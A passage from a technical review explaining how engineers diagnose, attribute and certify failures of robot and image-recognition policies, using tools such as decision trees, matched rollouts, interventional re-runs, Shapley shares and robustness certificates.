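This is the right answer if the afternoon brings both the glare and the bumps, and if nothing else affects both glare and failure. Suppose instead that workers turn the camera away from the sun whenever the glare is bad. Then glare causes the shift, which causes failures, so glare does raise the failure rate from 15% to 30%. Comparing only runs with the same camera position would hide this effect. The counts are identical in both cases, so the workshop cannot tell from the counts alone which is true. It would need other information, such as a note of when and why the camera moved.

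Records alone can therefore show that failures occur in use and which conditions accompany them, but inferring a cause requires assumptions about how those conditions came about. Small samples add further uncertainty. The difference in failure rate between 28 failures in 80 runs and 7 in 20 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so glare could still have a moderate effect even if the first story is true.

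### Sorting failures with a decision tree

When only two conditions are recorded, an engineer can inspect every combination in a small table, but with hundreds, a program has to find the combinations that matter. A decision tree does this by repeatedly dividing the runs in two, each time using the yes-or-no question that best separates failures from successes.

A common way to choose is to calculate a score, 2p(1 − p), for each group, where p is its failure rate. The score is 0 if every run in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them failed. For all 200 runs in the workshop, p is 22.5% and the score is 0.349. Dividing the runs by camera position lowers the average score to 0.318, while dividing them by glare lowers it only to 0.338. The tree therefore divides them by camera position first, and dividing the resulting groups by glare does not lower the score further. The group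 with a shifted camera has a failure rate of 35% and contains 35 of the 45 failures. If the log had not recorded the camera's position, the tree would have divided the runs by glare and shown the engineer the wrong factor.

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021), Singla, Nushi and colleagues applied decision trees to image classifiers without needing anyone to label the conditions. They took visual features from a second network, one trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels, because the features of such networks tend to correspond to things that people can see. They then used a tree to split ImageNet photographs by these features and find groups with unusually high error rates. To work out what a feature represented, a person looked at the images that activated it most strongly and the parts of each image that caused the activation.

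The person can misinterpret a feature. One that seems to represent bright windows might also respond to the pale walls around them. The tree also finds only an association, as it did in the workshop. If photographs with bright windows have many errors, the cause could be the window, the dark furniture in front of it, or the kind of room that has both.

A program that examines many groups of runs will find some whose failure rates look high only by chance. The engineer therefore needs to measure the failure rate again on runs that weren't used to choose the group.

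### Comparing pairs of similar runs

Once a tree has suggested a condition, an engineer can test it by pairing runs that differ in that condition but match in every other recorded condition. In the workshop, each run with glare must be paired with a run without glare that has the camera in the same position. Only 20 runs have a shifted camera and no glare, and only 20 have a normal camera and glare, so at most 40 pairs are possible and the other 120 runs go unused.

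Pairs in which both runs succeeded or both failed don't help to separate the effects of the two conditions. If b is the number of pairs in which only the run with glare failed, c the number in which only the other run failed, and n the number of pairs, the estimated effect of glare is

(b − c) / n.

At the failure rates in the table, random pairing would produce about six pairs of each kind, and so an estimated effect near zero. If b were 12 and c were 2, chance would be a poor explanation, because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 14 tosses less than 1% of the time. But with only 40 pairs, the estimate in the workshop has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it could easily miss an effect of about 9 points.

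The same design works for photographs with labelled attributes. To test whether glasses confuse a face detector, for example, one can compare pictures of people with and without glasses who are similar in age, pose and lighting. Good matches become scarce as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, more than five for every run in the workshop's log. Programs often use approximate matches instead, which reintroduces some of the confounding. Pairing also can't balance unlabelled attributes, and it fails in the same way as the adjusted rates when the tested condition causes one of the matched ones.

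### Causal networks learned from robot failures

A causal network represents assumptions about causes as a diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable also has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete set of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ).

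Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why Did I Fail?*, learned a network of this kind from simulated attempts to stack one cube on another. It predicts the chance of success from quantities such as how far the upper cube is off-centre and how high the robot drops it from. When an attempt fails, a program starts from that attempt's values and searches neighbouring ones, nearest first, until it finds a set for which the network predicts success. The explanation is the difference between the two sets, for example that the robot dropped the cube from too high and too far to the right.

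When they used the network on two physical robots of different designs, without retraining it, its predictions were 70% accurate. In their follow-up, *A Causal-Based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2023), the robot used the network to correct its position before releasing the cube, which reduced errors in stacking a single cube by 97%. This reduction is much better evidence for the network's explanations than accurate predictions are, because a prediction can be correct without identifying a cause.

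These explanations can trace a failure only to variables in the network. "Too far to the right" may result from a motor error or from glare that caused an error in the camera's estimate of the cube's position. The network can't be used to distinguish these causes unless someone adds glare as a variable and collects attempts with and without it.

Learning the arrows from ordinary logs is also harder than in a simulator, where the programmer controls how each attempt begins. Many learning programs start by checking which variables are still related when others are held fixed. In the workshop, glare and failure are unrelated once the camera's position is known, so such a program would leave out a direct arrow from glare to failure. But that pattern fits both a network in which glare makes people move the camera and one in which moving the camera lets in the glare. Shading the table would prevent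 failures only in the first. The workshop could find out which network is right by shading the table on randomly chosen days and leaving everything else as it was.

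## Finding the cause by changing conditions and running again

Shading the table on randomly chosen days is an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing while everything else stays the same. In a simulator, an engineer can repeat the exact rollout that failed. Suppose an arm misses a mug when the light is dim and the camera has moved. The engineer restores the light to its nominal level, leaves the camera and objects where they were in the failed run, and runs the policy again. If the arm picks up the mug, the failure depended on the dim light. If it misses again, restoring the light was not enough to prevent the failure, though the dim light may still have contributed.

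The re-run should also give the policy the same random numbers. A computer calculates these from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence, so reusing the seed repeats them.

Reusing the random seed may not reproduce the original run when a re-run starts partway through an attempt. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on a benchmark for software agents whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one with its original seed, and continued from there with a fixed program. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The original run had already used part of its random sequence, while the copies started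 the sequence again. Restoring the position in the sequence removed every difference. An engineer should therefore check that an unchanged re-run reproduces the original failure before changing any conditions.

### Matched pairs in RoboCasa-Shift

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started instead from nominal conditions and changed one factor. They tested the VLA GR00T N1.5 in a simulated household. From 16 candidate tasks, they kept the four that the policy completed in at least 12 of 20 nominal attempts: preparing a pan for soaking, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. For each task, they fixed 20 starting scenes and ran each scene once under nominal conditions and once under each of 12 changes, for a total of 1,040 rollouts. Each changed rollout had the same starting state and seed as its nominal counterpart. In a preliminary check, the policy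 repeated its actions when the seed was the same but not when it was uncontrolled.

Each row of the table covers 80 pairs. A new failure is a rollout that succeeded under nominal conditions and failed after the change, and a new success is the reverse.

| Change | New failures | New successes | Fall in success rate (points) | New failures before the first milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80% of normal | 7 | 6 | 1.25 | 0% |
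| Light at 60% | 5 | 7 | −2.5 | 40% |
| Light at 40% | 10 | 8 | 2.5 | 50% |
| External view turned by up to 2° | 4 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| Turned by up to 6° | 21 | 6 | 18.75 | 19% |
| Turned by up to 10° | 18 | 7 | 13.75 | 28% |
| Robot's base displaced by about 2 cm and 2° | 14 | 8 | 7.5 | 14% |
| By about 5 cm and 5° | 19 | 7 | 15 | 32% |
| By about 10 cm and 10° | 24 | 3 | 26.25 | 33% |
| Slight blur | 22 | 7 | 18.75 | 36% |
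| Moderate blur | 44 | 3 | 51.25 | 59% |
| Strong blur | 59 | 0 | 73.75 | 100% |

Turning the external view by up to 2 degrees changed the result in 8 of the 80 pairs, but the success rate stayed the same because four were new failures and four were new successes. Comparing only the average success rates would have missed these changes. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the new successes as evidence that a change makes the policy more robust.

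Comparing the number of new failures with the number of new successes helps to separate a change that harms the policy from one that merely disturbs it. A change that only reshuffled the results would produce about as many new failures as new successes. Dimming the light to 40% fits that pattern, with 10 new failures and 8 new successes. Turning the view by up to 6 degrees produced 21 new failures and 6 new successes. If the two were equally likely, at least 21 of the 27 changed results would be failures only about 0.3% of the time, so the turned view did real harm.

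Matching also removed much of the variation that makes robot tests noisy. The nominal success rate was 74%. Two unrelated sets of rollouts with that success rate would have different outcomes in about 31 of 80 pairs, whereas the smallest camera change altered the outcome in only 8.

The researchers divided every task into ordered milestones that the simulator could check, so they could see how far each attempt got. For the lettuce, these were turning on the water, starting to wash the lettuce, and washing it for long enough. The slight blur and the 6-degree turn lowered success by the same amount, but 8 of the 22 new failures with blur (36%) came before the first milestone, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) with the turned view. With so few failures, the difference could be chance. The effect of increasing the blur is much clearer. Under strong blur, all 59 new failures came before the first milestone.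 A milestone only marks where progress stopped, and the mistake that stopped it may have happened earlier.

All of these results come from one policy on four simulated tasks. The researchers also tried SmolVLA and π0, but SmolVLA succeeded in only 1 of 40 nominal attempts and π0 in only 2 of 40, so there were almost no successes for a change in conditions to disrupt.

Changing the scene partway through an attempt allows an even closer match. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,000 pairs of rollouts in which the robot performs identical actions until its gripper first comes close to a chosen object. The scene then changes in one rollout, for example because the camera shifts or the target moves, and stays the same in the other. The changes lowered the success rates of all fourteen policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, the VLA that did best after the changes,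 had 1,336 new failures and 264 new successes. The camera tests also indicate that a policy's success with a new view depends partly on what the robot was doing when the view changed, so moving the camera before an attempt may give a different result from moving it during a reach.

### Dividing the blame between two factors

When two factors have changed, an engineer may want to know how much each contributed to the failures. Suppose an arm has these failure rates (the numbers are invented):

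| | Camera in place | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 5% | 20% |
| Dim light | 10% | 75% |

Dim light alone adds 5 points to the nominal failure rate, and moving the camera alone adds 15. If the effects simply added up, the failure rate with both changes would be 25%. It is 75%, and the extra 50 points are the interaction:

75 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 50.

The two changes together raise the failure rate by 70 points, but how much of this each factor appears to cause depends on which one comes first. If the light dims first, it adds 5 points and the camera then adds 65. If the camera moves first, it adds 15 points and the dim light then adds 55. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings fairly, is the average over all possible orders:

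- light: (5 + 55) / 2 = 30 points
- camera: (65 + 15) / 2 = 40 points

The shares add up to the full 70 points. With two factors, each factor's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction, which is 5 + 25 = 30 points for the light and 15 + 25 = 40 points for the camera.

These shares don't predict how much a repair would lower the failure rate. Restoring only the light would lower it from 75% to 20%, and restoring only the camera would lower it to 10%. The two improvements, 55 and 65 points, add up to 120, more than the original 75, because the two repairs would prevent many of the same failures.

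Out of 100 rollouts with both changes, 75 fail. Suppose that restoring a factor never makes a successful rollout fail. Ten of these rollouts would fail with only the dim light and 20 with only the moved camera, and both groups would include the 5 that fail under nominal conditions. The two groups therefore contain at most 25 different rollouts. The remaining failures, at least 50 of the 75, would disappear whichever factor the engineer restored, so it is correct to blame either the light or the camera for them.

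Restoring one factor can also have almost no effect even when both are harmful. Suppose the nominal failure rate is still 5%, but 90% of rollouts fail with either dim light or a moved camera alone, and 95% fail with both. Restoring only the light or only the camera lowers the rate from 95% to 90%, while restoring both lowers it to 5%. An engineer who tried each repair separately would conclude that neither factor mattered. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because it has more than one sufficient cause.

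The interaction is now 95 − 90 − 90 + 5 = −80 points, and each factor has a Shapley share of (85 + 5) / 2 = 45 points. The shares correctly identify both factors as important, but they don't show that repairing only one would barely help. The engineer needs all four failure rates to see that. Measuring every combination takes many more runs as factors are added, since n factors that are each either nominal or changed have 2ⁿ combinations, or 128 for seven factors.

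### What a single re-run can establish

In the first invented example, a quarter of rollouts succeed even with dim light and a moved camera. If the engineer restores the light and runs the policy once with new random numbers, and it succeeds, the success may be due to the new random numbers rather than the light.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for software agents that corrects for such luck with a placebo. The program returns to a suspect step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue. For the placebo, it returns to the same step, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue. If the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 continuations with the new action and 3 of 10 with the original, the estimated effect of the new action would be 50 percentage points instead of 80.

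Robot policies can behave very differently when a trial is repeated. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) reports that where GR00T was most variable on LIBERO, two replays diverged by 11 to 41 centimetres. Cowling ran two identical sets of trials on a physical arm and got matching results at only six of ten ball positions, so a single re-run on a physical arm is weak evidence of a cause.

Using the same seed for both runs removes this luck, but a condition can still change individual results without making failures more common. In RoboCasa-Shift, turning the view by up to 2 degrees produced four new failures. Each one disappears when the view returns to normal, so by the basic test the turned view caused all four. But the same turn also produced four new successes, so there is no reason to expect that straightening the camera would reduce failures. Perhaps those attempts were so close to the line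 between success and failure that almost any disturbance would have changed the result. To tell a cause worth repairing from an accident of one rollout, an engineer has to repeat the test with several seeds and compare failure rates.

### Correcting one module at a time

The same test can locate a fault inside a robot's software. When a self-driving car misses a truck, the fault may be in any of the modules that detect objects in camera or lidar data, or in those that merge, filter and track the results. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IRCA, a method for finding the faulty modules. IRCA replaces a module's output with the correct answer, which a simulator can supply, and runs the scene again.

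Correcting the last module's output would always remove the failure, even if that module had only passed on someone else's mistake. IRCA therefore corrects the information that reaches a module and checks whether its output is still wrong. The search works as follows:

1. Where two branches of the software merge, IRCA corrects the output of the shorter branch. If the merged result becomes right, the search continues in that branch. If it stays wrong, IRCA marks the merging module as faulty and continues in the other branch.
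2. It divides the remaining chain of modules in half and corrects everything in the first half. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault.
3. It examines the first half separately, using the output at the end of that half, because a fault further along could hide any improvement.
4. It keeps dividing until it has classified every module.

The researchers tested IRCA on Autoware, an open-source driving system. They used seven groups of real faults from its developers' records and twelve groups of faults they inserted themselves. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of blamed modules that were faulty with the share of faulty modules that the method found. A perfect score is 100%. AID is an earlier method that assumes a single cause.

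| Faults | F1, IRCA | F1, AID | Corrected re-runs per diagnosis, IRCA | Minutes per diagnosis, IRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.4% | 75.0% | 2.99 | 4.67 |
| One inserted | 96.7% | 94.2% | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Several inserted | 88.6% | 63.6% | 2.51 | 3.91 |

The scores for real faults make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many of these failures had faults in more than one branch, and a method received full credit for finding the faults in any one branch. In one case, a neural network failed to detect a truck in the lidar data, while the other branch gave the truck the wrong shape. Correcting either branch could have prevented the failure. When the researchers scored the results against the faults in all branches, IRCA's score on the most complex version of the software fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. In three of the seven groups, the list of known causes also included a fault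 that IRCA itself had found and the developers then confirmed.

IRCA assumes that within one chain of modules, any single fault is enough to cause the failure. Apollo, another driving system, had two such faults when it missed two pedestrians. Its camera detector overlooked them, and its fusion module ignored results from earlier modules. Correcting the detector alone changed nothing, just as restoring one factor hardly helps when a failure has more than one sufficient cause. IRCA found both faults. It might miss two minor faults that cause a failure only together, although the researchers found no such case in the developers' reports.

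A re-run with corrections can also show that the perception software did not cause the failure. In another case, a simulated car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if the ramp were an obstacle. IRCA ruled out object recognition, and further investigation found that the planner was also reading raw, unfiltered lidar points.

IRCA's main practical limitation is that it requires knowing the right answer. A simulator provides this, but on the road the researchers had to rely on recorded logs and a person who watched for what the car missed. They diagnosed two failures on a real car this way, one involving a pedestrian standing next to a parked car and the other involving a traffic cone.

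### Simulating possible faults

A spacecraft approaching an asteroid can't repeat its approach and has no observer to supply the right answer, so Han and colleagues make the changes in a model instead. Their program simulates each fault that might have occurred and finds the one whose effects best match the spacecraft's measurements.

Researchers considered three faults that affect a spacecraft's camera: the scene moves too quickly because the spacecraft is rotating, the lens is damaged, or extreme lighting leaves too little visible detail. Six tests summarise the camera's output, for example by counting the surface features it detects and those that stay at the same place in the image. A damaged lens tends to increase the number of stationary features. Extreme lighting reduces the number of detected features but leaves the measures of motion fairly normal. A program simulates each fault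 30 times for a given position and movement to estimate the probability of every possible test result.

Bayes' rule then updates the weight w of each fault i when a new result r arrives:

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × P(r | fault i).

If lens damage and extreme lighting start with equal weights, and a result is four times as likely with lens damage as with extreme lighting, the weights become 80% and 20%. The spacecraft can also turn to a new angle at which the possible faults would produce more distinct results.

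Han and colleagues tested a severe and a mild version of each fault in simulation. Every method they compared, including simple thresholds, identified the severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its own movements identified all the mild ones, and random movements worked less well. Six cases are too few to give a general accuracy rate. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time and that it is among those the program simulates. If the true fault is missing from the list, the method will attribute the failure to another fault, because the weights still add up to 100%.

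The simulations have to cover every possible fault and every movement under consideration. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a causal model, learned beforehand, that identifies the main cause of a failed robot plan and suggests a correction without running new simulations. The explanations depend on the model's accuracy, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a real robot.

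### Replacing parts of a VLA's input

Engineers can still access a VLA's inputs, although it has no separate detector whose output they could correct. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured which of four inputs OpenVLA-OFT needs at each point in a task: the external camera, the wrist camera, readings from the robot's own body, and the instruction.

For each of 30 LIBERO tasks, they took one successful rollout and divided it into three to six phases at the points where the robot's movement changed. A block is one input during one phase, so a task with four inputs and five phases has 20 blocks. To remove a block, they replaced the input during that phase with an average image, an average reading or an empty instruction, then reran the attempt from the start. After the replacement, the policy received new images from wherever the arm had ended up, so removing an early block could affect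 the rest of the attempt.

The Shapley share of a block is the average amount by which its presence raises the success rate. Twenty blocks form more than a million combinations, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders and restored the blocks one by one in each order. This took 21 rollouts per order, or 2,688 for the task.

Nobody knows the true shares for a LIBERO task, so Kim and Park checked their sampling in an artificial game with a known answer. The average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation was above 0.89. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the blocks capture what matters to a robot. For LIBERO, they removed the highest-ranked blocks and measured how much the policy's success fell, on a scale where higher scores mean a better ranking. Their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking based on how much each block changed the robot's immediate action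 and 0.28 for a random ranking. Removing one block at a time scored 0.78, which is not clearly worse than 0.81, and needs only 21 combinations for 20 blocks.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In the tasks that vary spatial arrangement, for example, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the body readings mattered more later.

Some inputs could also substitute for one another, like the light and the camera in the first invented example, where either change alone did little harm but both together did a lot. In such pairs, the later input added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 8.2 points when it was missing. Kim and Park had selected the pairs because they showed this pattern, which partly explains the contrast. But the pattern held on average in new re-runs of 38 such pairs, where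 losing both inputs lowered the success rate by 6.6 points more than the two separate losses combined (95% interval 2.9 to 10.6). The later input often let the arm complete the task without returning to its original path.

These results show what a successful attempt depended on, which is slightly different from explaining a failure. An average image is unlike anything a camera would produce, so its strangeness may cause some of the harm. Using grey, blurred or noisy images instead gave similar but not identical rankings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

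### Monitoring and steering internal features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, November 2026) presents MIND, a method for finding explanations inside the policy network. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the thousands of numbers in one layer of the policy as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to become active in a particular situation. MIND compares the features with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", and names a feature after a concept if that concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must meet the same standard on episodes that were not used to choose it.

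While the robot works, a monitor compares the named features with their usual pattern in successful attempts. It raises an alarm when they differ too much and lists the features that contributed most. Suppose the gripper closes short of the bowl. If the feature for closing became active while the feature for being near the bowl stayed off, MIND attributes the failure to closing too early rather than to a wrong estimate of the bowl's position.

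To test whether the named features affect what the robot does, the researchers fixed one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and let the policy run. With OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 movement features, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Fixing other features at high values had little effect.

Steering π0.5 had the opposite effect from what the feature names suggested. Increasing a feature named for movement in one direction pushed the arm the other way, reducing the share of steps in the named direction from 36% to 6%, even though the feature reliably accompanied that movement. Association can therefore be misleading about cause inside a network too, even when a feature's name has passed a strict test.

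Ahmed and colleagues used steering only to check the features. They did not change the feature that MIND identified as the cause of a failure and rerun the attempt to see whether the robot succeeded, so MIND's explanations have not passed the basic test for a cause. The explanations also warrant caution because, in a comparison with known failures, MIND identified the right type in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA, while a simple rule applied to the same record identified 16. On a physical robot that had to put a pot and its lid on a stove, MIND was right for 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score.

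MIND is much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. It can diagnose a failure without re-runs, but it requires access to the policy's internal activations and a dictionary trained in advance. Training the dictionary for OpenVLA took three to four million sets of activations per LIBERO suite.

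### Several correct explanations of one failure

A robot with a separate perception module might reach for a mug in dim light and close its gripper too early. Suppose three engineers each prevent the failure with a different change. One restores the light. Another leaves the light dim but gives the policy the mug's correct position. The third leaves the light dim and the position estimate uncorrected, but suppresses the policy's internal feature for closing until the gripper reaches the mug. The external condition, the faulty module and the internal feature can all be correct explanations, because dim light may cause the wrong position estimate, which activates the feature too soon. These explanations can lead to different fixes, such as adding a lamp for the first or retraining the perception module on darker images for the second.

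The engineers can test whether dim light causes failures by making the position estimate wrong if they dim the light and give the policy the correct position. Suppose the failure rate is 5% in normal light and 60% in dim light. If the correct position brings the dim-light failure rate back to 5%, the light's whole effect comes through the position estimate. If the rate falls only to 35%, the estimate accounts for 25 of the 55 added percentage points, and dim light must also cause failures in some other way, perhaps by hiding the edge of the gripper.

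None of these studies made all three kinds of change to the same failure, so it isn't known how often the resulting explanations would be consistent with each other. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the weather and lighting in their simulated scenes but attributed the failures only to modules, so their results don't show whether better light would have prevented any of those failures.

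## What can be proved or estimated about untested conditions

Re-running a failed attempt can explain that failure, but it can't show whether other conditions would cause more. A search that finds no failures can't rule them out either. An arm that succeeds with the lamp at 30 and 31 degrees may still fail at 30.4, and no finite number of rollouts can test every angle in between. RoboMD's theorems are about search efficiency and don't show that untested conditions are safe. Researchers therefore use mathematical certificates, which cover every setting in a usually narrow range, and statistical bounds, which cover much more varied conditions but still allow for rare failures.

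### Bounding every image in a range

A certificate for an image classifier is a proof that its answer for a given image stays the same under every change in a chosen range, such as every rotation up to 10 degrees. The answer could still be wrong, so researchers usually report the share of test images for which the classifier's answer is both correct and certified.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG, a method from 2019, certifies rotations:

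1. It rotates the image by a sample of angles and records the value of each pixel. For each pixel, it fits one straight line below all the sampled values and another above them.
2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. It moves each line outwards until the pixel can't cross it at any angle, including those between the samples.

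Suppose a pixel's value is 0.02 above the lower line in the middle of a one-degree interval, and this gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Half a degree away, the gap could be as small as 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.03, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.03.

A verifier then carries these bounds through the network. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no rotation in the range can change the answer. If the scores overlap, the image gets no certificate, but the classifier may still label it correctly at every rotation in the range, because the bounds also include images that no rotation would produce.

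DeepG took about 40 minutes to check one small colour photograph for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. Cohen and colleagues replaced its step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their version certified the same share of images in about eight seconds each. Some of the gain came from hardware, because DeepG had run on an ordinary processor.

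Rotating a picture is simpler than moving a camera, which also changes the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the bounding method to camera movement for flat surfaces such as runways and road signs. The matrix

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

gives the new position of every point on the surface. K describes the camera's optics, R its rotation and t its shift, while n is the direction the surface faces and d its distance. The formula assumes that nothing stands in front of the surface. For scenes with depth, *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images that a camera could record from a continuous range of positions in a reconstructed 3D scene. Those bounds become loose when it is uncertain which parts of the scene are in front.

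### Voting over random changes

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on networks too large for exact bounds. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an image, and the most common label becomes its answer. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) matches the alterations to the type of change being certified. For example, it uses random changes in brightness to certify against brightness changes.

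Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel. The program draws b from a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. It finds that the label "mug" has a probability of at least 0.9 and every other label at most 0.1. The vote then can't change for any shift smaller than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) = 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.26.

Here Φ⁻¹(0.9), about 1.28, is the number of standard deviations below which 90% of a bell curve lies. In the worst case, all the wrong answers come from the brightest copies, those with b above 1.28 × 0.2 = 0.26. Brightening the original image by 0.26 would then move half of the copies into that region and tie the vote, so "mug" keeps its majority after any smaller shift.

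The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image. It holds only at a chosen confidence level because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. If all 100 copies receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that the label's probability is at least 0.93, which limits the certified shift to 1.5σ. Certifying a larger shift requires more copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the usual number is tens to hundreds of thousands per input and calls this impractical for large VLAs.

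Brightness is convenient because two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. But rotating a digital picture twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30, because each rotation has to estimate values between pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds the estimation error. Li, Rimanic and colleagues certify the image at many closely spaced angles against small arbitrary changes to its pixels, then show that the image at any angle in between differs from the image at a neighbouring certified angle by less than the certified amount.

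| Study | Images | Range of change | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Picture rotated up to 10° either way | 65% |
| Cohen and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Picture rotated up to 5° either way | 18% |
| Li, Rimanic and colleagues | ImageNet | Picture rotated up to 30° either way | 30.4% |
| Durand and colleagues | Runways | Camera shifted 10 cm | 16% |
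| Durand and colleagues | Runways | Camera rotated 1° | 1% |
| Durand and colleagues | Traffic signs | Camera rotated up to 5° or shifted up to 1 m | 0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks were trained differently. Li, Rimanic and colleagues trained their networks for smoothing, while the runway classifier wasn't trained for robustness. The traffic-sign result is also partly due to limited computing time, since the verifier timed out on 178 checks.

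Camera-motion smoothing applies the voting method to camera positions, but Durand and colleagues note that a later version needs a 3D scan of the scene. Its developers also proposed a benchmark for exact verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the task, which is to certify an indoor object classifier against camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The smallest camera turn in LIBERO-Plus, 2 degrees, is 8,000 times as large.

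### Changes that a certificate leaves out

The brightness certificate above covers only changes that add the same amount to every pixel. A cast shadow darkens only part of the image, and a box placed in front of the mug replaces some pixels. Dimming a lamp scales the light instead of subtracting a constant, and automatic exposure may then undo most of the change. Even a uniform increase in light can fall outside the certificate, because saturated pixels can't get any brighter. Separate certificates for brightness and rotation don't cover both changes together, but Li, Rimanic and colleagues certify some combinations, such as blur, brightness, contrast and shifts of the picture.

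*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid choosing the changes in advance. It finds the 500 images most similar to the one being tested and adds random noise mainly along the directions in which those images differ from one another. At a noise setting of 0.5, a smile classifier was correct and certified on 92% of 100 face photographs with this method and 45% with ordinary noise. But the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods, so the certified ranges differ too.

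The certificate also assumes that the noise keeps the shape calculated for the original image. A robot that received only the changed image would calculate a new shape from that image's neighbours, and the certificate doesn't cover the resulting vote.

### From one image to a whole attempt

When a robot acts on a certified image, its movement produces a new image that the certificate doesn't cover. A VLA's actions also nearly always change slightly when the image does, and the small differences that a certificate allows at each step can build up over a rollout.

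*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for harmful patches and textures that fit inside a square of known size in the image. It uses a set of masks placed so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. The policy calculates an action with one mask over the image, then recalculates it with each possible second mask added. Since one of the second masks must hide the patch, the first action is close to one that the patch did not influence if every recalculated action is close to the first. *CertVLA* sets the permitted distance with a conformal threshold and certifies a rollout only if every decision passes this check.

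Under patch attacks in LIBERO, π0.5 with this defence succeeded in 90.75% of rollouts, and 76.5% of rollouts were both successful and certified. In ten trials on a physical arm, the patch reduced successes from nine to four, and the defence raised them to six, three of which were certified. The certificate limits how far the patch can change the robot's actions, but it guarantees success only if the robot completes the task whenever its actions stay within that limit. It could cover a small new object that hides part of the scene, but not a shadow across the whole table.

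Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a complete control loop for a simulated car that must brake before an obstacle. A small network generates the camera image for any distance under a range of physical conditions, such as lighting. The verifier bounds the possible images, then the resulting braking commands, then the resulting distances and speeds, and repeats this for each time step. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 remained unresolved after 550 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all because the verifier had not reached them.

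Most of the failures have little to do with perception. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared, so at 30 metres per second it needs 57 metres to stop. It therefore can't stop in time from nearly a third of the starting points, whatever its camera records. The safe cells are safe only for images that the network generates, and no proof connects those images to a real camera.

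In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a statistical guarantee on how much small camera movements change a policy's commands. For one LIBERO task, they took 200 starting scenes, moved the camera randomly by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis, and measured the largest change in commands for each scene. They used the second-largest of the 200 results as a limit. For a new scene and camera movement drawn in the same way, the change has at least a 99% probability of staying within that limit. Special training lowered the limit from 0.191 to 0.111 in the policy's command units. The guarantee covers randomly drawn movements, not the worst one. The test also compares commands in states recorded beforehand, so it doesn't follow the arm along the path that the changed commands would produce.

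### Hundreds of runs without a failure

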